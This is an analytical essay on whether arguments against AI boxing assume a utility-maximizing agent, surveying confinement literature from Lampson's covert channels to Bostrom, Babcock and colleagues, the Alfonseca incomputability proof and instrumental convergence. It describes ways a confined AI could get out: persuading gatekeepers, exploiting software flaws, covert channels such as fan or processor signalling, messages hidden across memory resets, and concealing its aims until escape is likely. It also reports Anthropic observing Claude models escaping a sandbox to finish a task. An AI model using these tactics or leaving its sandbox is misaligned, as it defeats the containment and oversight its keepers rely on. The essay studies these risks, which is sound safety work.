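# Does the case against AI boxing depend on a maximizing agent?

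## What is AI boxing, and what is the argument against it?

AI boxing means running a possibly dangerous AI in isolation, so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its keepers control. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as equivalent terms. The hope is that an AI cut off from the world will be harmless even if it is unfriendly, as Bloom and Multicore write in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on a forum for AI safety research.

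Most researchers who have written about boxing doubt that it would contain a very capable system. The survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a general consensus that nobody could maintain the confinement, and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". The doubters often pictured the AI as an agent that works out which action best serves a single goal and then takes it. It is less clear how many of their doubts depend on that assumption.

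### An old box and a new one

In its older form, an AI box is a sealed computer with a text terminal. In an imagined dialogue from 2002 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, one speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the original programmers, who would keep the AI inside until they were convinced it was safe. The person who can release the AI is called the gatekeeper. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper about confined AIs that only answer questions, lists physical safeguards: a cage that blocks radio signals, no manipulators, little or no control over moving parts, and perhaps a concrete bunker with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. Such an AI can affect the world only through the text it shows to people.

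A programmer today is more likely to meet a different kind of box, the sandbox, which is a restricted computing environment where a program can run without reaching other systems. Coding agents, which are language models that read files, write code and run commands, often work inside one. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes an untrusted application with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. That would be too strict for a coding agent, which has to edit files to be useful. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the limits the company sets for its own agent, Claude Code. The agent can change files only in the directory where it is working, and its internet traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved servers. If the agent tries to reach anything else,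 the user is notified and decides whether to allow it, which makes the user a minor gatekeeper.

The new box is also meant to guard against more ordinary risks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists hidden instructions in a file that hijack the agent, careless users, and harmful actions that the model takes without being asked. Someone can want such a sandbox without believing that the model inside it is a hostile superintelligence.

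### The two classic objections

An AI that understands people better than they understand themselves could persuade, bribe or trick the gatekeeper into releasing it.

The AI could also hack its way out. Every box is made of software and hardware that have flaws, and a system good enough at finding them could use one to reach the machines outside.

A different kind of objection to boxing is mathematical. *On Controllability of AI* reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. A program that runs a second program and then does harm is harmful exactly when the second program finishes, and no general procedure can tell which programs finish. As the survey notes, the result covers only arbitrary programs. It leaves open whether engineers can contain a particular system, and it doesn't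 involve an agent with goals, so it plays no part in what follows.

### One decision, four kinds of system

The picture of the AI as a single-minded agent comes from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the number is higher the more the agent prefers the outcome. The expected utility of an action A is the average of these numbers, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent takes that action:

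EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o given A, and U(o) is its utility.

A maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value under one fixed utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but having to carry the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A maximizer therefore takes the umbrella, and does so again on every later day with the same odds and stakes.

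The exact numbers matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead, they still rank the same way, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the maximizer leaves it. Calling an AI a maximizer therefore means much more than saying it prefers some outcomes to others. Its preferences must be precise enough to determine how much risk it will accept for a given gain, and it must always act on them.

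A satisficer searches for an option that meets an aspiration level and does not optimize. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who described such an agent in 1955. With the original values and an aspiration level of 3, both options pass, and the satisficer takes whichever it considers first. With a level of 4.5, only the umbrella passes, so the satisficer makes the same choice as a maximizer, and nobody could tell them apart from this decision.

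A heuristic system acts on learned routines triggered by situations, such as taking an umbrella when the sky is grey, without weighing its options. Yudkowsky and Grognor, in *Adaptation Executors*, give human taste buds as a natural example. Taste buds favour calories because calories were scarce when they evolved, and they still do in people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients. A system with the umbrella routine acts like the maximizer on grey mornings, but on a bright morning with a 60% forecast of rain it leaves without an umbrella, because nothing has triggered the routine.

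An incoherent system's choices across occasions fit no single stable goal. For example, it takes an umbrella on Monday and leaves it on Tuesday, though the forecast and the stakes are the same. Indifference could produce the same switching, but then a small bonus for one option should end it, and with an incoherent system it may not. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure something close to this. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. The error equals bias squared plus variance, and "error-incoherence" is the share of it that comes from variance.

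Suppose taking the umbrella scores 1, leaving it scores 0, and 1 is the right answer. A system that always leaves the umbrella is always wrong in the same way, so it has a squared bias of 1, no variance and an error-incoherence of 0. A system that leaves it on half the days has an average of 0.5, a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. Its total error is half the first system's, but its error-incoherence is 0.5. Because the measure needs a known right answer, it captures how much a system's mistakes vary, but not every way a system can lack a goal.

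These distinctions bear on boxing because the usual story of a dangerous AI assumes one of the four kinds. Hägele and colleagues note that in this story the system has the wrong objective and also remains a coherent optimizer over a long time. They add that large language models are not optimizers to begin with, and that developers have to train them to act as optimizers. How far that training goes depends on the particular system, and a single action seldom reveals it, because any of the four kinds may take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain.

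### The argument in five premises

The case against boxing needs more than the two objections. It has five premises: the boxed system will try to get out (the motive premise); it can find a way out, through people or software (ability); it will behave well until an attempt is likely to succeed (concealment); one escape is enough for disaster (single failure); and a box tight enough to be safe makes the AI useless (usefulness). The conclusion is that nobody should rely on a box to make a very capable AI safe, which is a weaker claim than that boxes are worthless. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts most of the premises and still recommends a box, since good physical isolation would leave social engineering as the only way out.

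Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) give grounds for the motive premise in *The AGI Containment Problem*. They argue that an AI of about human level, while being tested, would probably want certain things whatever its final goal, such as to pass the test, take control of the test environment, influence the outside world (for example, by copying itself to other computers), and find the security holes that would make all this possible. They reason that an AI with a goal would want the means to achieve it. They say this covers a wide range of motivational systems, "though certainly not all".

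Their example of hacking out starts with an AI that plays Super Mario Brothers and whose only objective is a high score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number its memory field can hold. An AI that found the same bugs might notice that the surrounding software copies the score into a larger field, which could hold a higher number. It would then look for flaws in that software and end up running code directly on a server, from which it might discover the internet. The AI takes each step to get more points, and it doesn't need any interest in people to do so. Even with the network cable cut, an AI might send radio signals by shuffling electrons around in its own processors, a possibility that IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, takes from Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

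An AI might also get out by persuading people to release it. Yudkowsky's dialogue includes the line "Humans are not secure", and he supported it with role-plays in which he played the AI and talked human gatekeepers into letting him out. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* asks the reader to imagine a committee of extremely clever and persuasive people who work together perfectly and at high speed. Both texts are about a superhuman mind, and Yudkowsky's sceptic grants that a box might hold an AI less intelligent than a human. The ability premise is therefore a matter of degree. The ability needed to escape may be lower for software boxes, since Anthropic says it has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

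Without concealment, the keepers would see the AI's early, clumsy escape attempts and could fix the flaw or shut the system down. The premise that the AI conceals its intentions removes that chance. Babcock and colleagues argue that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even when the test is for a property it lacks. The Oracle paper applies the same reasoning to baits, such as extra resources that the AI can reach only by breaking its instructions. It concludes that baits are useful during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognize such an obvious trap.

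In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue for the single-failure premise by contrasting AI safety with computer security. Computer security practitioners try to reduce the number of successful attacks and expect to survive some. A superintelligent system might cause a catastrophe with no chance of recovery the first time it got past its safeguards, so no breach is tolerable, and no security system has ever been that good. They apply this argument only to general AI, and consider failures of narrow systems about as serious as ordinary security breaches.

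The usefulness premise is meant to block the natural reply that developers could build a tighter box. If Anyone Builds It's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* says that an AI whose computers were buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be "safe, but useless". Suppose instead that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who builds the inventions it describes. If she does not fully understand what she is building, the AI can in effect act on the physical world through her, even if she is neither weak nor gullible.

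This premise is the most open to compromise. Babcock and colleagues sort containment into light, medium and heavy according to how much it burdens the developers, and treat the choice as a trade-off. They think limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from talking its way out, but would also make it much less useful. The Oracle paper expresses more doubt that this would work. An AI that could answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need much longer to manipulate anyone, but ten such answers can form 59,049 different sequences, enough to carry a short hidden message.

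### Three meanings of "depends on"

Which of the five premises need a maximizer depends partly on what "need" means. Someone who says the case against boxing depends on a maximizing agent could be making any of three claims.

The claim that the case against AI boxing depends on a maximizing agent may be historical, meaning that the people who made the argument had a maximizer in mind. Their texts can settle that, but knowing the answer helps little in judging whether the argument is sound, since writers often illustrate a general point with an extreme case. For example, the Mario player pursues a single objective without limit, but the list of likely wants in the same paper is meant to apply far more widely.

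A stricter, logical reading is that at least one premise is false, or loses all its support, for any system that is not a maximizer. A single counterexample would refute this claim, such as a satisficer, a heuristic system or an incoherent system for which all five premises hold.

The remaining possibility is that every premise can hold without a maximizer, but some become less probable, which makes the conclusion less probable too. As an invented example, the motive premise might have a probability of 0.9 for a maximizer, and the other four premises together a probability of 0.5 if the motive is present. The whole argument then goes through with probability 0.45. For a system whose motive premise has a probability of only 0.3, with the rest unchanged, that falls to 0.15. The argument is still valid, and a 15% chance of an irrecoverable disaster would still be a strong reason not to trust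 the box.

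## Did the people who first argued against boxing assume a maximizing agent?

The early arguments against boxing mostly did not assume a maximizing agent. This historical claim is the easiest of the three to check, because the main texts usually describe the kind of system they discuss. Several use a maximizer as an example, but they explain why a box will fail to contain the AI by pointing to its speed or to its keepers' need to read its output, and these explanations seldom require a maximizer. Almost all of the texts do assume that the system wants something, which is a weaker but still substantive assumption.

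### A program with an owner

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the problem long before anyone applied it to advanced AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs a program (a "service") that someone else wrote, such as a tax calculator that needs the customer's income. Designers already knew how to stop such a program from reading files that the customer had not opened to it. Lampson worried that the service might send its owner the data that the customer had to hand over.

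In a simple leak, the service writes the data into a file that the owner reads later. Other leaks use things that nobody built for communication. If the owner gets a copy of the bill, the service can encode a few bits in the amount. It can also use file locks, which stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The service opens a file to send a 1 and closes it to send a 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file. Two more files serve as clocks, so each side knows when the other is ready for the next bit.

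Even without files, the service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can observe the change in performance. This channel is noisy, but Lampson points out that a suitable code will still get the data through reliably as long as the effect on the machine is not zero. The data rate may be very low.

He calls these last routes covert channels. Total isolation, in which the service may not call any other program, would close them all, but he finds that rule "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He prefers to let the customer determine what goes into each channel. For instance, the customer works out the bill in advance, and the operating system slows the service down or makes unnecessary disk requests so that its load reveals nothing. If that takes too many computing resources,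 the customer can limit the rate of the leak instead. At one bit per second, a covert channel carries about 11 kilobytes a day. That is enough for a list of passwords, but a large database would take centuries to leak.

The service has no goals. The motive belongs to its owner, and the program may be a fixed list of instructions. Even so, two of the five premises already apply to it in some form. Any resource that the service shares with other programs is a possible way out (ability), and complete isolation makes the service hard to use (usefulness). Something similar to the concealment premise also applies, although the service isn't waiting for an opportunity, because a leak generally leaves no trace, whereas wrong answers give the customer evidence.

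Lampson argued that a trustworthy operating system could block these paths, so he was not an opponent of boxing. His customer could lose some private data, so the single-failure premise doesn't come up. AI safety researchers later adopted the work as part of their history. MIRI (2014), a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, cites the study of covert channels as a precedent for starting safety research decades early.

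### Captives who think fast

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued against boxing by comparing the boxed machine to a captive person. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he was responding to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could safely use the results of superhuman machines confined by rules or physical barriers. Vinge asks readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the captive's time, he writes, the captive could come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set them free.

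At that ratio, one minute for the masters is almost two years for the captive, so the escape might take a few minutes of the masters' time. Vinge expects such a mind to burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would still give it more than 57,000 years to think.

Vinge's captive is a human being, and few people maximize a single quantity. His argument doesn't require a maximizer, but it does require that the captive want to leave. Readers assume this without noticing, because most of them would hate to be locked in. A machine that was just as fast but had no wish to leave might spend all 57,000 years on its masters' questions. Vinge's only support for the premise that a machine would want to leave is the comparison with a person.

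His premise about ability is more robust, since speed alone supports it. He calls a fast mind of human quality "weak superhumanity" and thinks something much stranger is likely to follow, but the weak kind is enough for his house example. He does not think speed can replace every other ability, and doubts that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would reach any human insight.

He also objects to Drexler's other proposal, which is to build rules into the machine. He argues that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less capable, so human competition would favour the dangerous versions. This is an economic form of the usefulness premise. It depends on rivalry between the people who build the machines, and would hold whatever the machines were like inside.

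Yudkowsky used a similar device in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story in which all of humanity is the captive. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. People gradually work out that the changes encode pictures from another universe, and that their own universe is probably a simulation running on a computer there. The first picture takes about a month and a half to arrive, and they then have ten years to study it before the next one starts.

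Humanity eventually learns how its alien keepers think, persuades them to grant access to their internet, and breaks into their computers. It then pays an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail, and the contents assemble themselves into tiny machines. The escape takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, so the humans run roughly 60 billion times faster.

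The story includes both classic objections, persuasion and hacking. It also includes concealment, since the captives pretend to be stupid so that the aliens won't notice their mistake, and the captives need to succeed only once. Yet their civilization doesn't resemble a maximizer. Its physicists hold rival theories for years, and its more careful thinkers doubt that the flickering is a message at all. It seems to act out of fear, because its people conclude that beings with so much power and so little sense are dangerous. Readers can easily share that motive, but attributing it to a machine would take further argument.

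The story does mention "a Bayesian superintelligence", which Yudkowsky thinks would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a film of a falling apple. A Bayesian reasoner revises its beliefs by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. "Bayesian" therefore describes how the superintelligence forms beliefs and doesn't specify what it wants, if anything. The passage is meant to support the ability premise by showing how much more a mind could learn from a little data than people do.

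### Values of some kind

Chalmers (2010) was more explicit about his assumptions. In *The Singularity*, he assumes that systems more intelligent than any human have goals, desires and preferences, all of which he calls "values". He concedes that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism, and defends it only as a reasonable working assumption. He discusses a utility function as a feature of one design, an AI programmed to follow decision theory. He treats AI produced by learning or evolution separately, because its builders can shape its values only indirectly, by rewarding or selecting certain actions.

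Chalmers also considers a boxed AI that answers questions or carries out tasks but has no goals of its own. He thinks such an AI would, on the face of it, pose fewer risks. He sets it aside partly because it may not be feasible, but mainly because he expects people to build autonomous systems sooner or later, if only by copying human brains into computers. That forecast does not show that the case against boxing would apply to a goalless system. In a footnote, he adds that writers on AI tend to assume a design in which goals are separate from reasoning, and that it is not obvious that all AIs, or even humans, work this way.

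David Chalmers's argument against what he calls a leakproof singularity starts with a virtual world in which AI can develop while people watch. The observers can't learn anything from it without information leaving the box and affecting them. They can also let the AI out, and what they see may influence whether they do. So far, the argument would apply to any simulation that people watch to learn something, including one of the weather.

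Information flowing in also matters. An AI++ that understood human psychology could work out which messages would get it released, and it could learn much about how people think from human texts, without a conversation. Chalmers therefore recommends keeping information about humans out of the virtual world, along with any hint that someone designed that world. Developers of language models instead train their systems on vast amounts of human writing.

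He concludes that if such a system "wants to escape, it almost certainly will". This claim is conditional on the system having that motive, and he doesn't argue that it will. He still thinks virtual worlds are almost certainly safer than embodied machines, and that they should allow at least some time to observe early systems.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to formalize Chalmers's problem. He defined the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He hoped only that the protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. *The AI containment problem*, an article on the philosophical debate website IAI, has much the same programme. It likewise calls secure long-term confinement unlikely, and its aim is to gain researchers a little more time.

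That article describes an AI that sends hidden Morse code signals by controlling its processor's fan. It uses Lampson's definition of a covert channel as one "not intended for information transfer at all". A program leaking data for its owner could use the fan equally well. The difference from Lampson's 1973 problem is that the AI, rather than the program's owner, wants the message sent. The case against boxing can therefore borrow its ability premise from the case of a program with no goals, and only its motive premise needs a new defence.

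### Controls for an AI that answers questions

The most thorough early study, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), examines ways people might control an Oracle AI, one that only answers questions.

In their introduction they use a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and would turn everything within reach into them, including people. But in section 2.2 they write that most of their methods "will not presuppose" a utility function. They add that nearly all of the methods work better if the AI has one, because whoever is confining the AI can use a goal that is written down. They wanted methods that would suit many designs because they thought it very hard to predict which approach would produce a general AI.

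They also start from a broader danger than the paperclip example. Intelligence implies an ability to achieve goals, so a superintelligent system should be much better at achieving its goals than people are at achieving theirs, which gives it a risky advantage in power. A satisficer can have the same advantage. It may have less reason to use it if it can reach its threshold by harmless means, but if every option that meets the threshold harms people, satisficing doesn't protect them.

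They sort the controls into physical ones, "epistemic" ones that limit what the AI knows, and motivational ones that shape what it wants. The first two kinds depend on having the AI in a box.

Physical isolation is the simplest control, but it still lets the oracle's answers out. A laboratory that makes a drug to the oracle's design acts for it, much as Alice does when she builds inventions she doesn't fully understand. The keepers could also run the AI slowly, which would remove the speed advantage that Vinge's captive had. But they would lose much of the benefit of having it, and a slow AI may still be cleverer than they are. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom want physical controls in every case, but don't think they are enough to make an oracle safe.

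Resetting is one of the epistemic controls. The keepers erase the AI's memory after each question, so that it can't build up a relationship with anyone or learn from how they reacted last time. Lampson had already required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. But the people still remember, so an AI could persuade a questioner to ask it a particular question after the reset, with a message to its later self hidden in the wording. Standard questions make this harder, but they also limit what people can ask.

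A more ambitious way to control information is to raise the AI in a virtual world, where it would never find out that its keepers exist. Chalmers's objection applies here, because the simulation is useful only if the keepers observe something. The AI may also notice that its world is artificial, perhaps from its own code, and the keepers might not realize that it has. Armstrong and colleagues end with a warning against naive reliance on this method.

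These shortcomings depend on different assumptions about the system. Physical isolation is not enough for any oracle whose advice people follow, even one that has no goals and is simply wrong about the drug. The hidden message trick works only if the AI plans beyond the reset and its later self wants to finish what the earlier one began. Its goal must therefore stay the same across resets, but a satisficer can have such a goal as well as a maximizer. The virtual world is no longer secret once the AI recognizes the signs of a simulation, but this is dangerous only if the AI then behaves differently.

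Motivational control would remove the problem at its source. One idea is to restrict an AI's goals to a limited region of space and period of time, so that it has no interest in anything beyond them. The paper suggests that a few good ideas might be enough to make these concepts precise. It calls motivational control potentially promising, but says it requires a better understanding of how AI motivation works.

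"Thinking Inside the Box" calls its review of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise". It still recommends work on oracles, because containing an oracle and getting accurate answers from it are strictly simpler problems than making an unrestricted AI safe. Even a perfect box would not solve the problem Vinge raised, that a competitor may build the same AI and not box it.

### Maximizers as illustrations

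In *Superintelligence*, published two years later, Bostrom covered the subject at book length. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarizes his scheme, in which boxing is one of four ways to limit what an AI can do. The others are to make it depend on a reward that humans control, to give it inferior hardware or data, and to set tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. A separate group of methods is meant to shape the AI's motives.

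His best-known examples are maximizers. An AI told to maximize happiness, for instance, might destroy all life on earth and run fast simulations of happy thoughts because that is more efficient. This example shows how a goal that people choose can go wrong, so it counts against one of the methods that shape an AI's motives. His objection to boxing, which is close to Chalmers's, is that complete isolation gives up the AI's benefits and even a minimal channel of communication cannot fully guarantee safety.

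The objection to controlling an AI with rewards depends more on whether the AI is a maximizer. An AI may not trust people to deliver a promised reward, or may worry that they won't recognize that it has earned one. A maximizer would gain from any increase in its chance of being rewarded, however small, so it always has a reason to take control of the reward. An agent content with a good chance of reward could leave the arrangement alone. However, this is an objection to incentives, which keepers can use with or without a box.

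Babcock and colleagues open their abstract by noting considerable uncertainty about the "properties, capabilities and motivations" of future general AIs, and the risks they describe include accidents and defects. The container is for testing a new system before use, and if the testers don't yet know the system's motivations, it has to work whatever they are. Their Super Mario player is a maximizer, but their list of likely motivations draws on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that covers many kinds of goal. With their later *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, they tried to help researchers build sandboxes for programs of all levels of intelligence, some of which would be too simple to have motivations.

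### A proof about every program

Alfonseca and colleagues later argued that containment is impossible in principle. They too introduce the subject with maximizers, such as game-playing systems that learn by maximizing a reward. They also speculate about machines that aim to maximize their own survival, but their proof doesn't rely on any of this.

The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure answers this correctly for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the result, running for ever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs for ever". The procedure would be wrong about this program either way, so it can't exist.

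Now suppose that someone has a procedure Harm(R, D), which always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program R on the input D will harm humans. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes T and I as its input and has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step is harmless, because T is an abstract machine with no connection to the outside world. The second step happens only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops:

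Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I

Anyone who had Harm could solve the halting problem by applying it to HaltHarm. Turing proved that nobody can solve the halting problem in general, so Harm does not exist.

To apply this to AI, the authors assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input and could harm people. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to include Harm, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

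HaltHarm has two steps and no preferences, and T might be a program that searches for prime numbers. Satisficers, heuristic systems and incoherent systems are all programs, so the theorem applies to them just as it does to maximizers.

For the same reason, the theorem reveals little about any particular AI, since a procedure can be right about the one program that engineers want to run without being right about all programs. The paper itself compares containment to the search for "busy beavers", simple abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method identifies them, and in 2016 about 40 machines with five states had resisted every attempt at analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable. The proof confirmed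 that the champion from 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver.

Engineers can also accept a checker that passes a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe. It will block some harmless programs, which the theorem allows. The theorem rules out a checker that always finishes, never passes a harmful program, and never blocks a harmless one.

A box also doesn't have to predict anything. It is meant to keep HarmHumans() out of the program's reach, whether or not the program would ever have got that far. The proof itself relies on a perfect box at one point, where T is harmless because it is isolated. A completely sealed machine would be safe without any calculation, and would fail the paper's definition only because the strategy must also allow every harmless action. The theorem therefore bears on the usefulness premise, by showing that no filter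 can release all the harmless output and nothing else. It doesn't show whether a superintelligence could break out of an actual box.

Another reply is that real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is correct but impractical, because a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

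Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this, acknowledging that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling. They reply that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in that way, because it would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that the theorem does not support. They also grant that people run phone apps every day without proof of safety, confident that nothing terrible will happen. They say only that it is "not obvious" that the same practical safety would extend to a superintelligence.

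They overreach when they turn to Rice's theorem (1953). They take it to mean that every property that some Turing machines have and others lack is undecidable, and they apply this to both intelligence and harm. But the theorem covers only properties of the function that a program computes. Whether a machine has more than ten states, for example, can be decided by counting them. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues formally that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent or contained, so these traits need not be undecidable. Harm depends on more than the function a program computes, since the same program can be harmless on a sealed computer and deadly when it controls the valves of a chemical plant. This criticism does not affect the proof with HaltHarm.

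### Nine texts compared

A premise rests on an author's picture of the system if the author's argument for that premise would fail if the picture were wrong. By that test, none of the nine texts needs a maximizer to argue against boxing, though seven need a system that wants something. The table also shows that the early arguments relied on the picture of a human captive as much as on that of a maximizer.

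| Text | Picture of the confined system | Premises that rest on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Lampson, 1973 | Untrusted program without goals, which leaks data to its owner | None; ability and usefulness hold for any program |
| Vinge, 1993 | Human-like mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers | Motive (a captive's wish for freedom) and ability (speed) |
| *That Alien Message*, 2008 | Human civilization, faster and cleverer than its keepers | Motive (fear of the keepers), ability and concealment |
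| Chalmers, 2010 | System with values of some kind; a utility function in one design only | Motive, stated as a condition, and ability (superhuman grasp of psychology) |
| Yampolskiy, 2011 | Superintelligence that might signal through covert channels | Motive; ability carries over from Lampson |
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2012 | Question-answering AI with goals; paperclip maximizer as an example | Motive, and ability where the AI has to plan beyond a reset |
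| Bostrom, 2014 | Superintelligence with a goal, often a maximizer in the examples | Motive, most of all where keepers rely on rewards |
| Babcock and colleagues, 2016 | General AI with unknown motives; score maximizer as an example | Motive and concealment, for systems that pursue goals |
| Alfonseca and colleagues, 2016 | Any program at all | None; the theorem bears on usefulness |

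## Would a system that maximizes nothing have a reason to leave its box?

A system that maximizes nothing could have a reason to leave its box, and it could also try to leave without anything that counts as a reason. Some maximizers would stay inside. For the motive premise, the early writers mostly needed a system that wants something, and the usual defence of that premise is that wanting almost anything is enough to give a system a motive to leave.

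### Means that suit almost any goal

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced AI would tend to protect its own existence, keep its goal unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal was. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine that fetches coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence.

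*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combined this idea with a second one. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If both are true, people can't infer a superintelligence's final goals from its intelligence, but they can predict some of the means it will pursue.

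Almost any goal looks easier to achieve from outside the box. A system there can reach more computers, more information and more people to work with or deceive, and its keepers can no longer simply turn it off.

Bostrom infers what an agent will pursue from what would be useful to it, and two philosophers have disputed that inference. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Escape may likewise be useful to a boxed AI, but whether it tries depends on the odds of success, what it would lose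 by failing, and what else it cares about.

### One escape decision

Suppose an AI can keep working in its box or attempt to escape, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the keepers catch the AI and shut it down. A maximizer makes the attempt if

p × V(outside) + (1 − p) × V(caught) > V(staying)

where each V is the value of that result to the AI. As an invented example, let the AI's goal be to solve puzzles, with one unit of value for each puzzle. It can solve 100 in the box and 1,000,000 outside, and none after a shutdown. With p = 0.001, the attempt has an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 1,000. That is more than 100, so the maximizer tries to escape, although it will fail 999 times out of 1,000. It would try at any probability above 1 in 10,000.

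If the AI's utility is capped at 120, puzzles beyond the first 120 are worth nothing to it. An escape attempt is then worth 0.001 × 120 = 0.12, so the AI stays. It is still a maximizer and still prefers being outside, but it would try only if its chance of success were above 83%. The uncapped AI would also stay if capture were bad enough. If being caught is worth −1,000 instead of 0, the attempt is worth only 1,000 − 999 = 1.

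A satisficer with a threshold of 90 could stay or try to escape, since staying is worth 100 and the attempt is worth 1,000 in expectation. If it considers its present work first, it keeps working. If it picks at random from ten acceptable plans and nine are escape plans, it tries to escape nine times out of ten. With a threshold of 150, staying no longer passes, so the satisficer has to make the attempt. A more cautious satisficer might accept only options that will probably meet the threshold, rather than options whose average value meets it. It would reject the attempt, which almost always ends with a value of 0.

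A heuristic system might learn to look for another route whenever something blocks it, such as a refused network connection. Because it doesn't compare the three values, it would try even if its chances were tiny and capture would be a disaster for its task. If nothing blocked it, it would stay where it was, even with the door open and a million puzzles outside. Training could easily produce such a routine, because an agent that gets past errors completes more tasks. The Claude models that Anthropic has seen escape a sandbox to complete a task may have been doing something similar.

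An incoherent system may try to leave its box on Tuesday after staying put on Monday, even though the odds and stakes are the same. A lasting wish to be free couldn't explain the attempt, but the system would still have made it.

Maximizing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an escape attempt. A satisficer with a high threshold and a system with the obstacle routine are both counterexamples to the strict, logical reading of the claim, as far as motive is concerned. Maximizing without a cap still makes an attempt more likely, because a very small chance of a very large gain can be enough to prompt one.

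### Counting reward functions

These examples use invented values, so they don't show how often a system would have a motive to leave. Finding that out requires a way to survey many possible goals at once. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented the first formal theory of this kind.

The analysis uses Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy yields the highest total discounted reward.

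In the paper's main example, the agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a single state that it can never leave. The right exit leads to a room with two further states, and the agent can stay in either of them or move between them. The left room is similar, except that the agent can't stay in one of its two states and has to keep leaving it and coming back.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many reward functions:

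POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

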